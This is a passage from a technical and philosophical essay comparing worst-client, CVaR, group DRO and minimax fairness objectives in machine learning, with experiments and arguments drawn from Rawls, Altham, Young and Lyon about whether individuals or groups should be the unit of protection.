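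A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so with all mixes allowed this is the worst client's risk.

Even with unlimited data, minimizing the average loss can leave one client with a higher risk than necessary. An example with two clients that supply the same input proves this. The correct label is always 1 for the first client, and 0 or 1 with equal probability for the second. With the usual logarithmic loss, a model that minimizes the average gives label 1 a probability of 3/4, so the first client has a risk of 0.29 and the second a risk of 0.84. A probability of 1/2 would give both clients a risk of 0.69, which lowers the worst risk but raises the average from 0.56 to 0.69.

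The training program adjusts the model and the client weights together. At each step, it uses a few sampled examples to estimate how to lower the weighted loss, and updates the model's parameters accordingly. It also raises each client's weight in proportion to that client's loss, then moves the weights to the nearest set that are non-negative and sum to 1, which takes weight away from clients with low losses. It returns the average of the models from all the steps. For convex losses, which have no false minima, the expected gap between the returned model's worst-case loss and the lowest achievable one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps.

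The experiments by Mohri and colleagues compare two or three large groups and contain no individual users. One divided the Adult census data into 413 people with doctorates and 32,148 without, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Accuracy for people with doctorates, the worse-served group, rose from 69.6% to 71.5%, while overall accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.1%. Another combined film dialogue with written documents. Perplexity improved from 97.0 to 86.3 on the documents, which were harder to predict, but worsened from 62.5 to 78.5 on the dialogue. A third used three classes of clothing. Mohri and colleagues advise against using each client as a unit when there are very many clients, and suggest clusters of similar clients instead, such as people with the same native language.

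### From the worst client to the worst share

*Device Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues, 2020) kept the single device as the unit and replaced the maximum with CVaR, under the name superquantile. *Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data* (Pillutla, Laguel and colleagues, 2021) extended the method and tested it more widely. The threshold θ in these papers is the α used here.

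In each round, the server sends the model to a random sample of clients, and each client computes its own average loss. The clients and the server then estimate the loss threshold that separates the share α of clients with the highest losses from the rest. Every sampled client adjusts the model on its own data, but clients below the threshold set their weight to zero, so the server averages only the versions from clients above it. The server can train several models this way with different values of α and let each user pick the one that works best on their own data.

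The clients in both tests were individual people. In one test, a model recognized characters written by 1,730 people, with a median of 179 characters each. In the other, a model judged whether tweets by 877 Twitter users were positive or negative, with a median of 69 tweets each. The table gives the neural networks' error rates on test clients, averaged over five training runs. The 90th-percentile error is the rate that the worst-served tenth of clients exceed.

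| Training objective | Handwriting, mean error (%) | Handwriting, 90th percentile (%) | Tweets, mean error (%) | Tweets, 90th percentile (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 16.6 | 28.5 | 30.2 | 49.7 |
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | 16.1 | 26.2 | 30.3 | 46.5 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 15.5 | 23.7 | 33.6 | 50.5 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 16.4 | 25.5 | 52.0 | 86.5 |
| Worst client (approximation) | 33.0 | 45.1 | 37.7 | 57.8 |

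On handwriting, CVaR over half of the clients clearly helped the badly served writers and also lowered the mean error. Writers with little data improved more than they did under two rival methods. On tweets, the best setting beat average-loss training by about 3 points at the 90th percentile, but results varied by about 4 points from run to run. Linear models gained about a point or less on either task. At α = 0.1, the tweet model did worse than guessing, probably because only about five of the 50 sampled clients contributed to each round.

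The last row is weaker evidence against the worst-client objective than it seems, because Pillutla and colleagues didn't run Mohri's algorithm. They substituted a method that raises each client's loss to a high power, having found it more stable and similar in performance. The row shows that an approximation to the maximum trained badly on these data, but not that the maximum is the wrong aim.

Training a personal model is an alternative to the worst-user objective for users with enough data. When Pillutla and colleagues continued training the handwriting model separately on each test client's own examples, the 90th-percentile error fell to 8.7% whether the shared model came from average-loss training or from CVaR at α = 0.8. Personal models also help when two users want different outputs for the same input, which no single model can provide. A new user with no labelled examples still has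 to rely on the shared model, so the worst-user objective matters most for new and occasional users.

### The tenth-percentile reviewer

A developer can also use the individual user as the distributive unit only in evaluation. *WILDS* (2020), a set of tests of how well models handle unfamiliar data, includes a task in which a model predicts star ratings from the text of Amazon product reviews. The reviewers in the test set don't appear in the training set. The evaluator computes the model's accuracy for each reviewer and reports the 10th percentile of those accuracies.

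The units here are individuals, or at least individual accounts. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes a version with 245,502 training reviews by 1,252 people and 100,050 test reviews by 1,334 others. Its method gives the model 20 more reviews by the same person, without their ratings, as evidence of how that person rates. Without using a worst-user objective, this method raised both average and 10th-percentile accuracy compared with ordinary training on the pooled reviews.

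The 10th percentile is less demanding than CVaR because it is only a cut-off. If a model becomes useless for reviewers who are already below the cut-off, the 10th percentile doesn't change, but CVaR over the worst tenth gets worse.

### Users in language-model training

Recent objectives for language models often refer to diverse users, but the distributive unit is seldom a person. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trains a model against the least favourable mix of preferences, where a preference is a set of weights on several reward scores. Training on the average over preferences can serve rare ones poorly, just as training on average loss can serve a small group poorly.

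This objective protects a possible set of preference weights, which perhaps nobody holds. Two people with the same weights count as one unit, and one person who wants brief answers at work and long ones at home counts as two. The objective improves results for the worst-served preference, which would mean serving the worst-off user only if each person had one stable set of weights and the training rewards measured what that person wanted.

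*DARC* (2026) comes a little closer to considering individual users. It selects among candidate responses to a prompt, treats satisfaction with each response as varying across users or raters, and penalizes responses that some of them would strongly dislike. But it calculates the penalties separately for each prompt. If one person were the dissatisfied rater on a hundred prompts in a row, the penalties would be the same as if a hundred different people had each been dissatisfied once, so this method doesn't account for Ana's situation either.

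Part of the reason may be missing data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with at least two types of user, pooled choices between responses can't be used to determine which response has the higher average reward across users. Suppose 70% of people choose answer A over answer B seven times in ten, and the remaining 30% choose A one time in twenty. Overall, A gets 50.5% of the choices. It would get the same share if everyone had the same very slight preference for A. Under the standard model, which infers how strongly a user prefers a response from the odds that they choose it, B has the higher average reward in the first population and A in the second. Training therefore needs some information about who made which choice even to maximise average reward, and a worst-user objective needs at least as much.

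### Few requests, unequal use and personal identifiers

A user's measured average is a noisy estimate of how well the model serves them, so selecting the users with the lowest averages tends to select unlucky ones. The Amazon test set has an average of 75 reviews per person. If the model's true accuracy were 70% for every reviewer and each had 75 reviews, chance alone would put the measured 10th percentile near 63%. Part of any gap between the average and the 10th percentile is therefore sampling noise, and that part grows as the number of reviews per user falls.

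The same problem appears in the theory. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that Mohri and colleagues' guarantee depends on the client with the fewest examples, and is loose when clients have only a few hundred each. With 1,000 clients, 200 examples per client and losses between 0 and 1, one term of the guarantee alone allows a gap of 0.16 between measured and true risk at 95% confidence. With 20 examples per client, that term rises to 0.50.

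Defenders of the individual user have two replies. The first is to use CVaR over users, which averages many noisy estimates instead of relying on the highest one. The handwriting results suggest that this works if the tail contains enough people. The second is to merge similar users into clusters, as Mohri and colleagues recommend. This steadies the estimates but gives up the individual user as the unit, because a cluster's average can hide Ana's loss just as a group's does.

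Unequal use raises a different problem. In their experiments, Pillutla and colleagues weighted each client by its number of examples, so the worst share was a share of the data rather than of the people. Suppose nine users make two requests each and a tenth makes 82. Each light user then has a normal share of 0.02, and at α = 0.2 can never carry more than a tenth of the total weight, however badly the system serves them. With equal weight per person, the limit is a half. One argument for weighting by use is that heavy users depend more on the service. But if people use a system less because it fails them, weighting by use gives the least protection to those who have nearly stopped using it. Equal weights fit the moral argument better, though they make the objective more sensitive to noise from users with few examples.

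The last objection is that grouping losses by user requires a record of which user produced which loss, and that record is personal data. Example-level CVaR doesn't need such a record. Federated learning reduces the problem by keeping the examples on the device, but a client's average loss can still reveal something about its owner. Pillutla and colleagues therefore have each client add random noise to a coded version of its loss, and use a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the total. The noise makes the threshold less accurate. In a test with 256 simulated clients under a strict privacy setting, a search for the median could return the 36th or the 64th percentile.

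Stricter privacy also raises error more under the worst-user objective, CVaR, than under average-loss training. In a test on artificial data from 2,500 clients, privacy was tightened by lowering ε, which limits how much the output can reveal about any one client, from 10 to 3. This raised the 90th-percentile error by 1.64 points under CVaR at α = 0.5 and by 0.2 points under average-loss training. CVaR still had the lower 90th-percentile error at ε = 3.

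## The case for the group

A worst-user objective can single out users whose few requests went badly by chance. Errors that affect a whole social group are harder to attribute to chance.

Suppose a speech recognizer mishears 10% of requests overall, but 15% of the 2,000 requests from speakers of a minority dialect. If the true rate for these speakers were also 10%, chance would typically move the measured rate by less than one percentage point, so the gap almost certainly has another cause. The training recordings may contain too little of the dialect, which is a defect of the system. That shortage may in turn reflect a defect of society, if broadcasters and employers have long preferred another way of speaking and few recordings of the dialect exist. A defender of the group as the distributive unit holds that developers should address such errors first, because they have a cause that somebody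 can change.

A defender of the individual user can answer that Ana's failures may have a cause too. If the recognizer got her speech wrong 200 times out of 200, nobody would call it chance. The defender of the group therefore also has to appeal to future users. A fault that affects speakers of a dialect will also affect the next speaker who signs up, while the cause of Ana's failures may affect only her.

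### One step of group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave group DRO the form that later papers build on. Every training example carries a group label, and training looks for the model that achieves

the minimum over models of the maximum over groups k of rₖ,

where rₖ is the average loss in group k. As with Mohri's clients, this equals the maximum over all possible weightings of the groups. The label only sorts the losses during training. The model doesn't receive it as an input, so people don't have to declare a group to use the finished system.

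The algorithm alternates between two updates. The first raises the weights of groups with high losses:

new qₖ = qₖ·e^(η·rₖ) / Σⱼ qⱼ·e^(η·rⱼ)

Here qₖ is the group's current weight and η is a small step size. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1 again. The second update adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss under the new weights.

In the speech example, suppose the weights start at the groups' shares of the data, 0.8 for the majority and 0.2 for the minority, with η = 0.1. Model A has a risk of 1.625 for the majority and 5 for the minority. Multiplying each weight by e raised to η times the group's risk gives 0.8·e^0.1625 ≈ 0.941 and 0.2·e^0.5 ≈ 0.330, which sum to 1.271. Dividing by that sum gives new weights of 0.741 and 0.259, so each minority request now counts 1.4 times as much as a majority one.

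That single step changes which of the four models looks best. A scored 2.3 and G scored 2.5 under the starting weights, but under the new ones A scores 2.50 and G scores 2.46. Under G, however, the majority has a higher risk than the minority, 2.625 against 2, so a second step lowers the minority's weight to 0.248, and A looks best again. A trainer who could only choose among finished models would go back and forth between the two. Actual training changes the parameters gradually, so the model and the weights can settle together.

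Sagawa and colleagues designed their weight update to address this kind of instability. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at every step, and they found it unstable in some settings. Theirs works from one example or a small batch at a time, shifts the weights gradually, and adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training. They prove the same 1/√T rate for convex losses as Mohri and colleagues, but neural network losses aren't convex, so the proof doesn't cover the networks they tested. The search for guarantees in such cases continues in *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026), which includes group DRO among the problems it treats and lists uses in healthcare, recommendation and language processing.

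A simpler approach is to fix the weights in advance, for example by sampling every group equally often. For convex losses, the group DRO solution is always optimal under some fixed weights, but finding those weights is no easier than solving the original problem. For other losses, such weights may not exist. Suppose one model has risks of 0 and 1 on two groups, a second has risks of 1 and 0, and a third has a risk of 0.6 on both. The third has the lowest worst-group risk, but under any fixed weights one of the first two has a weighted average risk of 0.5 or less, so minimizing that average never selects the third.

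### Large networks and strong regularization

Group DRO can only redistribute error that exists during training. A large neural network can often memorize its training data, which brings the loss close to zero for every group. The same network then nearly minimizes both the average loss and the worst-group loss, but it may still fail on new examples from a small group.

Sagawa and colleagues showed this on three data sets. In Waterbirds, which they built by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show one on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the network classifies hair as blond or dark, and blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it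 or does neither. Words such as "never" occur mostly in contradictions, and in only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples does a sentence with such a word follow from the other.

In each data set, the network can take a shortcut (the background, the person's gender, or the presence of a negation word) that works on most examples. Sagawa and colleagues therefore defined a group for each combination of shortcut and correct answer, which gave four groups in each image data set and six in MultiNLI.

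They then trained networks with different amounts of regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. One form, the ℓ2 penalty, adds a term to the loss that grows with the size of the parameters. They raised this penalty to 10,000 times its usual level on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. Another form, early stopping, ends training after a few passes through the data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

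| Regularization | Objective | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Average loss | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Standard | Group DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | Average loss | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | Group DRO | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | Average loss | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With standard regularization, training accuracy was at least 99% for every group under both objectives, and group DRO made almost no difference on two of the data sets. On Waterbirds it gained 17 points, an exception that Sagawa and colleagues pass over. Strong regularization kept the networks from memorizing the whole training set, so the choice of objective affected where the errors fell. Under average-loss training they fell in the small groups, and on the image data worst-group accuracy dropped below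 its level under standard regularization. Group DRO kept the small groups' training accuracy high, and most of the gain carried over to new examples. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1 to 3 points. The ℓ2 penalty did not help on MultiNLI, so the finding is that the network has to stop short of a perfect fit, by whatever method works for it.

Even then the smallest groups did worse on new examples than in training. On Waterbirds with a strong penalty, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group and by 1 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. A group of 56 examples gets 0.134·C and a group of 1,000 gets 0.032·C, so the algorithm gives the smaller group more additional weight in training.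 This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by about one point.

In a wider search over training settings, equal sampling of the groups came close to group DRO on Waterbirds, with worst-group accuracy of 88.0% against 91.4%, and was further behind on CelebA, with 83.3% against 88.9%. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, below even average-loss training, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Much of the benefit on the image data therefore came from simply giving small groups more weight, and adapting the weights during training mattered most for text.

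Later work has found the same limit outside these benchmarks. *OxonFair* (2024), which presents a fairness toolkit, reports that when models are already optimal for the worst group, minimizing that group's loss gives solutions indistinguishable from those of average-loss training. Group DRO will therefore probably help little when a model has memorized its training data, however well the groups are chosen.

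### Minimax group fairness

Sagawa and colleagues minimized the highest group loss to stop networks from taking shortcuts. Fairness researchers arrived at the same objective from a dispute about what equal treatment requires. Many fairness methods try to make error rates equal across groups. In *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020), Diana, Gill and colleagues instead minimize the highest group loss and let the groups' losses differ. Their algorithms repeatedly call an ordinary learning method with no fairness component, and can work with the overall error rate or with only false positives or false negatives. A hospital screening for a disease could, for instance, minimize the highest rate of missed cases in any group.

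Equal losses can leave everyone worse off, as the earlier comparison of equal risks of 5 with risks of 2 and 2.6 showed. Diana and colleagues found data sets on which the minimax approach was strictly preferable to equal outcomes.

The maximum can also miss harm to groups other than the worst-off. If a change to model G raised the minority's risk from 2 to 2.6, the worst-group risk would still be 2.625, so the objective would not penalize this pointless harm. A refinement by Martinez and colleagues, which *OxonFair* implements, chooses the model with the highest overall accuracy among those that do as well as possible for the worst-off group. This rules out the pointless harm while still giving the worst-off group priority.

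Diana and colleagues also allow a relaxed version in which the developer sets a ceiling on every group's loss, above the lowest ceiling that all groups can meet. By lowering the ceiling in steps, the developer can see how much overall accuracy falls as the worst-off group gets more priority.

### When a group's data are unreliable

Group DRO guards against a change in the mix of groups, but it assumes that each group's examples are representative of that group. In the speech example, it estimates the minority's risk from four requests. If those four came from a quiet room, the estimate is a poor guide to the risk on requests from a busy street.

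Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, add a second adversary inside each group. The first still chooses the weights on the groups. The second may alter the group's data, within a limit on the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total cost of moving one distribution's probability to turn it into another. The objective becomes

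the minimum over models of the maximum over q of Σ qₖ·sₖ,

where sₖ is the highest average loss that group k could have under any distribution within a set distance of its data.

Computing sₖ exactly is usually intractable for a neural network, so the method replaces the limit with a penalty. For each training example, it searches for a nearby altered example that maximizes the loss minus γ times the size of the alteration. It averages the results within each group, updates the group weights by the exponential rule above, and then updates the model. When γ is very large, the penalty outweighs any increase in loss from altering an example, and the method reduces to ordinary group DRO.

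They tested it on the Adult census data, with six groups defined by race (White, Black or other) and whether the person earned more than $50,000. Each education level was equally common in the training data, while the test data had the natural mix. Averaged over ten runs, worst-group accuracy was 8% for average-loss training, 56% for group DRO and 61% for the extension. The extension's 5-point lead over group DRO is modest, since its results varied by about 6 points between runs. When they varied the test data from 90% higher-educated to 90% lower-educated, group DRO reached only 40 to 45%, while the extension stayed at 60 to 63%. They report the best penalty setting for each mix, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is, though in the first test its worst-group accuracy stayed above 58% across the settings they tried.

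The experiments used a small network with two hidden layers and 200 training steps, so we can't tell from them whether the second adversary could replace strong regularization in a large network. It might help, since Sagawa and colleagues observed that Wasserstein-type robustness keeps training loss from vanishing. A network that has memorized an example may still have a high loss on an altered copy of it.

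### Rawls and the worst-off position

Rawls's difference principle compares social positions, each with a representative person whose prospects stand for those of everyone in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, the principle requires a society to choose the economic system that makes the least advantaged class better off than any other feasible system would, provided that the chosen system respects equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. On a quick reading, group DRO is the same principle with risk in place of income.

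Many writers read the principle as giving priority to the single worst-off person. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, show that Rawls rejected this reading. He wrote that the parties who choose the principle do not think of the least advantaged as "literally the worst off individual", and that we should aggregate to some degree over the expectations of the worst off. This helps the case for the group, because it makes an average over many people central to the principle.

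But Rawls's suggestions for who belongs to the group are less helpful. One counts everyone with less than half the median income, and another uses the average income and wealth of unskilled workers as the cut-off. Both select people by how little they have, whatever their dialect or race. In training, the closest counterpart would be CVaR over users, which also selects people by how badly they fare and then averages their losses. Group DRO instead starts with a partition drawn on other grounds and then finds the part that fares worst.

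Rawls called defining the least fortunate group a serious difficulty and admitted that any definition would be somewhat ad hoc. Tungodden and Vallentyne show that, under a few plausible conditions, if the group is everyone below a relative cut-off such as the average, the difference principle can never rank one outcome above another that gives the worst-off person more. This removes almost all of the aggregation Rawls wanted. The aggregation survives if the cut-off is an absolute level, or if the cut-off depends in the right way on the position of the worst-off person.

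Robert Nozick saw no reason why people choosing principles of justice should think about groups when they could think about individuals. He also found it unclear why Rawls left out groups such as people with depression or paraplegia. Anyone who lists groups for group DRO faces the same question of why each missing group was left out.

### Altham's regrouping

In 1973 the philosopher J. E. J. Altham showed that redrawing the boundaries between groups can, by itself, change which economy the difference principle selects. *Objections to John Rawls's difference principle* (Edward, 2026) describes his example, a table of the effects of two economies on three groups. The principle selects the second economy, but if two of the groups are merged, it selects the first, even though the people are the same. Altham proposed a revision to deal with the problem.

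The speech example behaves in the same way. If Ana has a group of her own, perhaps because she is the only user with a particular speech impairment, the three groups are Ana, the other majority users and the minority. Model U then has the lowest worst-group risk, at 3, while E scores 4, A scores 5 and G scores 6. If Ana is merged with the rest of the majority, G has the lowest worst-group risk instead, at 2.625. The loss on her two requests rises from 3 to 6, although only the grouping has changed.

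This criticism damages group DRO more than per-example or per-user objectives. The boundaries of an example or a user are mostly given, though shared devices can blur those between users. A developer who must define groups can often define them to favour a model they already have. Some partitions may still be better than others, but the criticism shows that the difference principle can't determine which to use, so a defender of the group needs some other reason for choosing a particular one.

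A separate worry is that the maximum over groups ignores group size, as the difference principle does. Edward describes an example by Parfit and John Broome about three constitutions for India in 1800. The first gives Indians and British 100 each, the second gives Indians 120 and British 110, and the third gives Indians 115 and British 140. The difference principle favours the third, because its worst-off group gets more than the worst-off group under either of the others. Parfit and Broome doubt that this is best if there are many more Indians than British, since moving from the second constitution to the third takes from the large group to give more to the small one. Someone who defends the maximum over groups for the sake of minorities will reply that the average already takes numbers into account, but this reply is weaker when the small group is the privileged one.

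### Young's comparison of groups

In *Equality of Whom?* (2002), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that judgments of injustice need comparisons between social groups, which is a reason to choose some groupings over others. When one person earns less than another, the explanation could be choice, luck or many other things, but if women earn less than men across a whole economy, the comparison directs attention to the laws, institutions and habits that constrain women as a group. A list of individual incomes that didn't record gender would not reveal the pattern.

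Young thought of groups as places in society where advantage or disadvantage accumulates, rather than as sets of people with a shared essence. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes this as a shift from groups as identities to groups as structural positions. On this view, including members of a marginalized group is not enough to end an injustice, and one must also ask how their position became a disadvantage. Group DRO has a similar limit. Giving a dialect more weight in training can lower its error rate, but it won't change the reasons why so few recordings of the dialect exist.

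Young (2011), in *Status Inequality and Social Groups*, also connected groups with status. She agreed with the legal scholar Owen Fiss that status harm requires us to think in terms of groups, although she found his idea of a group too close to a natural kind. Fiss had argued that the Equal Protection Clause of the United States Constitution protects groups from harm to their status, and that a rule of treating like cases alike is too weak to do so. Average-loss training follows that rule exactly, since it gives every example the same weight, whatever its group. Yet if a service regularly fails on one dialect, its speakers and everybody else may conclude that the dialect is not normal speech.

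Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, develops Young's argument into a two-part test for which groups matter. Membership of the group must help to explain why its members fare badly, and people acting together must be able to change this. If people with surnames from N to Z were, by coincidence, much poorer than people with surnames from A to M, their poverty would matter, but their surnames would not explain it, and nobody would campaign for justice for them as a group. Dalits in India are different, because caste helps to explain their disadvantage.

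The test gives an answer to Altham. A boundary is justified if it follows a cause of disadvantage, and two groups should stay separate if their disadvantages have different causes. People can still disagree about causes, and in practice a developer may have only a correlation to go on, but evidence can at least help resolve such disagreements.

### Only persons matter in the end

An individualist will object that only persons can have claims on a developer, because only persons suffer or hope. On this view, a group may be useful as evidence of a problem or as part of its explanation, but its average has no rights. A group can also combine people with very different lives, so its average can look acceptable while one member fares terribly, as Ana does under model G.

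Lyon accepts that individual persons are the ultimate source of moral concern and that each matters equally, but he denies that every evaluation must therefore take individuals as its units. A change in the position of women today alters what is possible for women not yet born, and nobody can list those women or calculate the effect on each. A judgment about the group is the only practical way to take them into account. A policy evaluation that measures only the effects on existing individuals will miss these consequences.

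The same holds for a training set, which records some past users of a system whose future users are unknown. A worst-user objective protects people in the data and, if they are typical, people like them, whereas a group objective concerns a position that future users will occupy.

Lyon also argues that privileged members share one disadvantage with the rest of their group, even if they share little else. A Black banker on Wall Street may be rich and still be unable to get a taxi to stop for him, and a wheelchair user may be an aristocrat and still find no ramp at a government building. Similarly, a wealthy speaker of a minority dialect uses the same speech recognizer as a poor one.

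This response shows that group comparisons are compatible with individualism, but not that the training objective has to use the group as its unit. A developer could compare error rates between dialects, find a gap, collect more recordings, and then train with a worst-user objective. An individualist can accept all of this because the group comparison serves only as evidence. To justify group DRO, a defender has to argue that a group's members share enough of the problem for the group average to represent them reasonably well. This is plausible when a recognizer handles a dialect badly for all its speakers, but much less so when a group's members have little in common beyond the category they selected on a form.

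### Social groups and engineering groups

Group DRO works the same way however its groups are defined. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) makes this clear by deriving group DRO, for groups of equal size, from a more general problem. In that problem, an adversary may choose any n examples that all lie at distance 1 from one another. The derivation sets the distances so that only members of the same group qualify, which means the choice of distances determines the groups.

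The waterbirds on land are an engineering group. Its members are pictures, which can't be disadvantaged and have no claims against the developer. Sagawa and colleagues defined the group because high error there would show that the network was relying on the background. It easily passes the first half of Lyon's test, since the background explains the errors, but no person occupies the position. The group matters morally only because such a shortcut could harm people in a real application. If a network classified X-rays using marks left by a particular scanner, patients at hospitals with other scanners would have a serious complaint, and training with groups defined by scanner could protect them.

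Such patients also show that the boundary between the two kinds of group is not fixed. Lyon places groups on a continuum, from people who briefly share a situation, such as a queue for a bus, to groups like castes and genders that shape whole lives. His example of a group moving from the first end toward the second is asylum seekers in the United Kingdom. Patients who share a scanner are near the bus queue end, but if the older scanners are all in poor districts, the scanner group also starts to reflect social position.

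Many benchmarks define their groups by both a social category and the correct answer. The smallest group in CelebA is blond men, but gender is included because a network can use it as a shortcut to hair colour, and a man whose hair is wrongly labelled dark suffers very little harm. Konti and colleagues combine race with income, which is the correct answer in their task, so one of their groups is Black people who earn more than $50,000. *OxonFair* notes that its own groups are ethnicities or genders, while the minimax methods it compares itself with also divide each of these by the correct answer.

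The Adult data show why it matters how groups are defined. A model that predicts a low income for everyone would be right about 88% of Black people, 78% of people of other races and 74% of White people, because those are the shares with low incomes. If groups were defined by race alone, White people would be the worst-served group. If they were also divided by income, it would be clear that the model is wrong about every high earner of every race. A lender using this model would judge all 555 Black high earners too poor for a loan, and their complaint would be based on a real social position, not only on a modelling problem.

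High worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is therefore good evidence that group DRO can stop a network from relying on a known shortcut, but not that the method treats people fairly. A developer can also drop a group that was defined only to remove a shortcut once the network no longer relies on it. Speakers of a minority dialect still deserve attention after the performance gap has closed, because the conditions that left them out of the first set of recordings may leave them out of the next.

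## Does protecting the worst examples protect disadvantaged groups?

A developer who wants to protect speakers of a minority dialect, but has no record of who speaks it, can't use group DRO. Example-level CVaR doesn't need that record, and its value at level α is an upper bound on the risk of every group that makes up at least a share α of the data. Training lowers this bound but may not lower the group's own risk, because the worst share α of examples may be mislabelled, unintelligible or inherently hard examples from groups that the model already serves well.

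### Ceilings and actual risks

In the speech example, a developer who minimizes example-level CVaR at α = 0.2 chooses model E, whose ceiling is 4, over model G, whose ceiling is 5.5. G's ceiling is higher only because Ana's two requests and two hard majority requests make up the whole tail. With model E, the minority has a loss of 4 when 2 was attainable.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that the ceiling CVaR places on group loss is loose, and that the model with the lowest CVaR may not have the lowest worst-group loss. For a group that makes up exactly a share α of the data, the ceiling equals the group's risk only when the group's examples are the worst in the data, apart from ties. The guarantee is therefore most informative when the group's examples are nearly the same as the highest-loss examples, and a developer without group labels can't check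 whether they are.

Choosing E isn't necessarily a mistake, since Ana has a real complaint about her losses of 6 under G. But suppose a faulty phone had garbled her two recordings and the four hard majority ones so badly that no listener could understand them. Without those six, CVaR at α = 0.2 over the remaining fourteen requests is 5 for A, 4 for E, 3 for U and 2 for G, so the choice changes from E to G. The losses are the same whether the recordings are garbled or Ana is hard to understand, so an objective that uses only the losses can't distinguish the two cases.

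### Right-or-wrong scoring

The difficulty is greater for classifiers, which people usually judge by how often they are right. Give each wrong answer a loss of 1 and each right answer a loss of 0, and suppose a classifier is wrong on a share e of the examples. If e is at most α, the worst share α contains all the errors, plus enough right answers to make up its size, so its average loss is e/α. If e is larger than α, errors fill the tail and the average is 1. Therefore

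CVaR at level α = min(e/α, 1).

For a given α, this number depends only on the average error. CVaR ranks classifiers in the same order as average error does, except that all classifiers at the cap of 1 tie. A classifier with the lowest average error therefore always has the lowest CVaR, though others may share it.

Suppose a minority supplies 20% of the data. One classifier is wrong on half of the minority's examples and on nothing else, so its average error is e = 0.1. Another is wrong on 12% of each group's examples. At α = 0.2, the first has a CVaR of 0.5 and the second 0.6. A developer who minimizes either CVaR or average error would therefore pick the first classifier, despite its 50% error rate on the minority.

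Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved a result of this kind for objectives that limit how unequal the weights can be, including the chi-square objective of Hashimoto and colleagues. With only two possible losses, the adversary can only move weight from right answers to wrong ones, and how much this raises the weighted loss depends on how many answers are wrong. In practice, a developer who chooses training settings by their robust error will choose the ones with the lowest ordinary error. Zhai and colleagues extended the result to CVaR with the short derivation above.

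Training programs can't easily minimize a right-or-wrong loss, so they use a graded substitute that also measures how confident the classifier was. Robust and ordinary training aren't equivalent under this substitute, so they can produce different classifiers. Hu and colleagues show that ordinary training with a steeper loss could also settle on any classifier that robust training settles on. A steeper loss penalizes large errors more heavily, which makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers without making its accuracy, the measure that matters, robust. Hu and colleagues conclude that in classification the steeper loss does more harm than good.

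The objection doesn't apply when people care about the graded loss itself, such as the number of misheard words. Models A and E could score differently in the speech example because its loss was graded. If the developers instead counted a request as failed whenever its loss exceeded 3.5, A and E would fail on ten requests, G on six and U on four. Each model would fail on at least a fifth of requests, so CVaR at α = 0.2 would be 1 for all of them, even though A and E would fail on every minority request and G and U on none.

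Hu and colleagues' remedy lets the adversary reweight only whole groups, which the developer defines by class, by finer category or by the time and place of data collection. They tested it with linear classifiers, measuring error under the least favourable mix of groups within a set limit. On the Adult data, with the two income classes as the groups, this error was 30.4% for both average-loss training and robust training over single examples, and 19.1% for robust training over groups. Training over groups raised ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. On a set of satellite images grouped by class, their method did no better than average-loss training. It also requires someone to define the groups, and avoiding that requirement is the main advantage of using single examples.

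Zhai and colleagues propose choosing among several classifiers at random. Suppose there are five, each 90% accurate, and at most one is wrong on any given example. Drawing one at random for each input keeps average accuracy at 90%, but no example has more than a 20% chance of a wrong answer. CVaR at α = 0.1 is then 0.2, whereas a single classifier with the same accuracy has a CVaR of 1. To build such a set, their method trains classifiers in sequence, gives more weight to examples that earlier ones got wrong, and then calculates how often to use each. On four data sets, the mixtures had a lower CVaR at small α than a single classifier trained to minimize average loss.

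But a mixture can lower CVaR without helping a group. A group's expected error under the mixture is a weighted average of its errors under the separate classifiers, so if each of the five misclassifies half of the minority, the mixture's expected error on the minority is also half. The mixture only spreads the errors more evenly over the minority's examples. Zhai and colleagues also point out that people could exploit the randomness, for instance by applying for a credit card repeatedly until they get a favourable classifier.

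### Which examples entered the tail

In 2021, *Just Train Twice* compared example-level CVaR with group DRO on the three data sets that Sagawa and colleagues had used and on CivilComments. CivilComments contains online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. Comments that mention certain identities, such as a religion, are more often toxic in the training data, so a model may treat the mention as a sign of toxicity. The evaluation pairs each of eight identities with each of the two labels, which gives sixteen overlapping groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets.

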